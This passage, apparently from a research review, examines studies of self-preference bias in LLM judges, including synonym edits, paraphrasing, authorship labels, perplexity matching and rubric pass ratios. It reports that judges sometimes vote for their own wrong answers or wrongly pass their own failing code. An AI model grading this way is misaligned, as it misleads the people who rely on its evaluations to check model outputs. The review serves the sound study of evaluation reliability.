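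*Breaking the Mirror* separated deserved votes from undeserved ones, and its contrast vectors reversed 97 percent of the undeserved votes. But it did not test substitutes for the judge's own summaries, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might have cast many of those votes for any inferior summary. In the later study by Roytburg and colleagues, the same judge voted for its own inferior answers an average of about 36 percent of the time across seven datasets, only about 1 point more than for substitutes. None of the datasets involved news summaries, so the bias in the steering experiment may have been different. If it was similar, the vectors had very little self-preference to remove, and most of the votes they reversed were ordinary mistakes about quality.

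## Do changes to the text and to author labels point the same way?

Fine-tuning and steering change the judge, possibly in more ways than the experimenter intended. Other experiments change only what the judge reads, either by editing a text to make its author harder to recognize or by attaching a label that names its author. If the judge's votes then change, the cause can't be weights damaged by fine-tuning or a steering vector that also encodes fluency.

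Changing the text or the author label introduces its own confounds. An edit that hides an author's style may also make the text worse or less familiar to the judge. A label that identifies which model wrote the text can also influence the judge through that model's reputation.

### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng, who also co-wrote the 2024 fine-tuning study, edited answers to questions from QuALITY, the reading comprehension test. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answers against the others'. The researchers kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and dropped votes that changed with the order of the answers.

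They focused on harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. The correlation of 0.63 between recognition and preference comes from about 6,700 of these cases. However, not every vote for a wrong answer reflects self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their evaluator quality baseline to this setup, Llama-4-Scout voted for its own wrong answers more often than for other models' wrong answers, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B voted for their own less often.

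To make recognition harder, the researchers had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Recognition and harmful self-preference both fell, and recognition fell most in the more capable judges. The researchers also tabulated results for four more judges. The preference figures below, calculated from the published accuracies, are the share of harmful cases in which the judge voted for its own wrong answer.

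| Judge | Preference before | Preference after | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Self-preference and self-recognition both fell in all four judges, as the recognition account predicts, but the sizes of the two drops don't correspond. Mistral's preference fell by almost seven points and its recognition by about one, while GPT-OSS lost about three points on each. Mistral also picked out its own text only 8 percent of the time, yet still usually voted for its own wrong answers. It apparently often preferred texts that it attributed to someone else, unless the 8 percent figure counts answers that changed with the order of the texts as failures.

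Two checks make it unlikely that the edits caused most of the effect by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng showed the same original and edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Every judge reacted more strongly to the edits when the edited answer was its own. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 answers before and after editing and found no difference in quality.

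The edits do much less to rule out familiarity as an explanation. The researchers took the idea for them from methods of detecting machine-written text. Some of these methods make a small edit and treat a large change in perplexity as a sign that the model measuring it also wrote the text. So replacing two words probably makes an answer less familiar mainly to the model that wrote it. A judge that just prefers familiar text would also react more to edits of its own answers, even if it didn't recognize them as its own.

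The edits didn't always make judges more accurate, either. When the researchers included pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. Since DeepSeek became more accurate in the harmful cases, it must have rejected enough of its own correct answers to outweigh that gain. Any method that makes a judge favor its own text less naturally tends to cause such errors, whatever the reason the judge favored it.

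In a second experiment, on programming problems, an outside model restyled wrong solutions that two Llama judges had written, without changing the code's output. Across twelve combinations of judge and competing model, accuracy rose in eight and stayed the same in four, while recognition fell in only seven. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against GPT-3.5 rose from 22.7 to 54.5 percent, but its recognition hardly changed (13.6 and 14.3 percent). The samples seem to be tiny, since those accuracies match 5 and 12 correct votes out of 22, so any single combination is weak evidence. Still, restyling evidently can change preference without a matching change in recognition.

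### Rewriting the competitor's answer

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both rose above their original levels.

The researchers propose that a judge with no stylistic cues left picks the answer it agrees with. Paraphrasing changes an answer's wording but not the option it defends. In a harmful case, the judge has already chosen the wrong option once, so it is likely to find that option convincing again. It can also tell from the option which answer it wrote.

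This result counts somewhat against the claim that recognition causes preference, even though the two measures again moved together. In the researchers' explanation, both depend on what the judge believes about the passage, so the judge doesn't have to identify an answer as its own before preferring it. That belief would be a common cause different from familiarity or a preference for some style.

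The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the familiarity account. If judges favored familiar wording, the paraphrase should have helped the competitor's answer, but it hurt it. The account could still be right if judges find arguments for their own chosen option more predictable than arguments for another option, even when the style is similar. That may be the case, but it would make familiarity hard to separate from agreement.

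Another possible explanation is that editing makes an answer slightly less convincing. That would explain why the judge favored its own answer less after the synonym edits and the competitor's answer less after the paraphrase. It would also explain the recognition scores if judges tend to say they wrote the answer they think is better. The quality checks mostly rule this out for the synonyms, but the researchers report no similar checks for the paraphrases.

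Rewriting both answers would be fairer, because any harm from editing would affect both. Doing so reduced self-preference in the experiment that Żatuchin cites. Chen and colleagues also conclude that response style affects the bias and can help to reduce it. The recovery after paraphrasing may depend on editing only one answer, or on a task in which the two answers always disagree about a fact, so it doesn't show that style is unimportant.

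To test whether judges favor their own style or their original answer, Mahbub and Feng also had the judge write an explanation for the competitor's correct option and the competitor write one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own explanation. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that these judges recognize and prefer their own writing even when it argues against their original choice. But a strong model probably also writes a better argument for a correct option than a weaker competitor does, which would be a good reason for it to change its answer.

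### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Changing the labels avoids the problem of damaged text, since the experimenter can show the same words under different names. In a small experiment in their 2024 study, Panickssery and colleagues labeled both summaries in a pair with their sources, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then favored the other author's summary when it carried their own label. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

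It isn't obvious why the effect appeared in only one dataset. Without labels, GPT-4 strongly favored its own CNN/DailyMail summaries, so a label may have been too weak to overturn that preference. That wouldn't explain the result for GPT-3.5, which slightly disfavored its own summaries there and so should have been easier to sway. Llama 2's result is less surprising because it mostly chose by position.

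Labels that name real models have another problem, because a judge may favor some names over others. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Muskan Saraf and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's blog posts with true labels, false labels and no labels. Claude's preference for its own posts was 46.7 percent without labels and 60 percent with true ones. When the same posts carried Gemini's name, support for them fell to 18.5 percent.

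The researchers write that judges favored whatever they believed to be their own, but some of their figures suggest otherwise. In one condition, they labeled Gemini's posts as Claude's and Claude's posts as ChatGPT's. Gemini chose its own posts, labeled as Claude's, 51 percent of the time, and Claude chose its own, labeled as ChatGPT's, 54 percent of the time. The judges may have recognized their writing, liked its style or been swayed by the rival's good reputation, but the labels gave them no reason to believe the posts were their own.

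Chae and colleagues avoided both model names and most differences in style. The models chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 prewritten ones, and judges scored each set from 1 to 7. The judges therefore never saw a sentence that any of the models had written. The sets still contained information about which model chose them, since a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

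In the blind test, with controls only for quality and severity, the average self-preference across all ten judges was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. In another analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average self-preference was not significant, but the effect varied considerably from judge to judge. The blind test is therefore evidence against a general tendency toward self-preference, though individual judges may still have favored or disfavored their own selections.

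The researchers then paired 400 of a judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored about equally when blind to the author. They showed the judge each selection separately, with either the "your own selection" label or the label naming another language model. The self-label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, while the real author made a difference of only 0.02 points.

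Comparing these scores with the blind ones shows the effect of each label. Six judges raised scores for text labeled as their own and lowered them for text labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels.

A follow-up used 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling proposals as the judge's own raised overall scores by about 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. If judges simply favored their own work, the label would not lower any score. It may instead change what a judge expects of a proposal, perhaps making it look more ambitious and therefore harder to carry out.

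### Why names didn't increase the bias in medicine

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the September 2026 study of medical answers, eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. With names hidden, judges placed their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

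On a subset of 200 questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with every answer labeled with its model's name. The bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. It shrank for seven of the eight judges, but only the reduction for Claude Opus 5 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

If judges favor text they identify as their own, and recognize it imperfectly when author names are hidden, then revealing the names should have increased the bias. The researchers conclude that judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning rather than explicitly identifying the text as their own. The result fits that view, but there are at least three ways to reconcile it with the recognition account.

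- The judges may already have recognized most of their own answers, in which case the names told them little. The study didn't test recognition.
- A visible name may prompt a judge to guard against favoritism, which would offset any increase.
- A judge may not know its own name. The study describes labeling each answer with the model that wrote it, but not telling the judge which model it was.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* gives some support to the last possibility. It tested whether models associated their own names with positive words. When researchers accessed the models through an API, without the usual chat interface, the models didn't reliably identify themselves and their self-preference disappeared. Telling them who they were brought it back. These word associations don't show how a judge treats a text, but they suggest that "your own selection" is a much clearer cue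 than "GPT-5.6 Sol". This could be one reason labels had such different effects on story selections and medical answers.

### From believed authorship to ordinary judging

According to the recognition account, a judge first infers from a text that it is the author, then rates the text more favorably because of that inference. A label identifies the author, so the judge doesn't have to infer it, and a label experiment can test only the second step.

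This matters for the size of the effect as well as for its existence. Suppose that the effect of a label is proportional to how strongly the judge believes it, and that an unlabeled judge attributes 60 percent of its own texts and 40 percent of other authors' texts to itself. Applying the average label effect from the story experiment gives an expected self-preference of

0.43 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.09 points

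on a seven-point scale. An accuracy of 60 percent is about what St. Amand and colleagues estimated for an average judge comparing its text with an equally able author's. A large response to labels is therefore compatible with a very small bias in blind judging.

Chae and colleagues suggest that the self-preference disappeared in their blind test because the selections gave the judges too little to recognize. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the judges which selections were their own, so the test can't show whether the judges failed to recognize their selections or recognized them without favoring them.

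### Is familiarity enough?

Wataoka and colleagues offer the main rival explanation. They found that judges favor low-perplexity text more than human raters do, whoever wrote it, and concluded that the bias is fundamentally a preference for familiar text. If so, judges would not need to recognize their own writing to prefer it.

The comparison with human raters makes it less likely that low-perplexity texts scored well only because they were better. But the researchers didn't change the perplexity of any text, so another property of predictable writing could be responsible. A judge might also mistake familiar texts for its own and favor them for that reason, in which case recognition would still be part of the explanation. The results for Llama3-8b-Instruct are evidence against that possibility, because its authorship claims hardly depended on perplexity.

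Familiarity may explain only part of a judge's preference, even where it should matter a great deal. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between relative perplexity and preference, which is roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. With the difference in perplexity held fixed, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

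Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity more directly. Each model had characteristic selections, which should have seemed familiar to it, yet the blind judges didn't generally favor their own. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models all chose from the same prewritten sentences and didn't control the wording. Chae and colleagues also point out that familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical selection. This shows that familiarity isn't the only influence on a judge, but it could still cause most of the bias when there are no labels.

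### Comparing outputs at matched perplexity

The most direct comparison of the two explanations is in Pombal and colleagues' study of rubrics. To measure self-preference, they took how often a judge passes its own output on a criterion that the output fails, and divided it by how often the judge makes the same mistake with unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

The ratios vary widely. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9 percent of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Some of this gap may reflect subtler mistakes in GPT-5's code. But the ratio was still between 5 and 12 in comparisons with one strong rival at a time, using only tests that both models had failed.

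Another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, had a ratio of 6.0 for its own code and 9.0 for GPT-5's. A judge that favors code because it recognizes it as its own should favor its own code most, unless it mistakes a related model's code for its own. Shared programming habits or shared misunderstandings of the problems would explain the pattern more easily.

The researchers could also measure perplexity for nine judges with publicly available weights. They divided all the outputs each judge saw into four groups by perplexity and calculated the ratio within each group. Only the lowest-perplexity group is informative, because a judge's own outputs rarely appeared in the others. The last two columns of the table come from their separate split by recognition.

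| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Own outputs the judge claimed | Own outputs it did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench has a wide 95 percent interval (1.10 to 2.61). On IFEval, all nine judges had ratios slightly above 1 before matching, but there is no sign of self-preference at similar perplexity. Matching by quarters is also crude, because a judge's own outputs are probably the most predictable even within the lowest-perplexity quarter. Familiarity could therefore still explain part of the 1.48 ratio.

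The ratios for claimed and unclaimed outputs differ strikingly only for code. On IFEval they are too close to distinguish. On HealthBench, judges treated the outputs they claimed about the same as other models' outputs and were stricter with the ones they didn't claim. If recognizing an output made a judge lenient, the HealthBench ratio for claimed outputs should have been clearly above 1.

Even the large gap on LiveCodeBench is only a correlation, because the judges themselves decided which outputs went into which group. Suppose that half of all failing programs contain subtle errors and half contain obvious ones. A judge passes 60 percent of the subtle failures and 20 percent of the obvious ones, whoever wrote them, so it passes 40 percent of other models' failures. It also tends to claim code that looks correct, and claims 80 percent of its own subtle failures and 20 percent of its obvious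 ones. Its ratios are then

claimed: (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.40 = 1.3

not claimed: (0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.7

This judge has no self-preference, but the split makes recognition appear to cause one. The researchers didn't match the claimed and unclaimed outputs for perplexity, so familiarity could create a similar gap if judges both claim and pass the most predictable code. They also didn't split the other models' outputs by whether the judge claimed them, so we don't know whether a judge is just as lenient with code it wrongly claims as its own.
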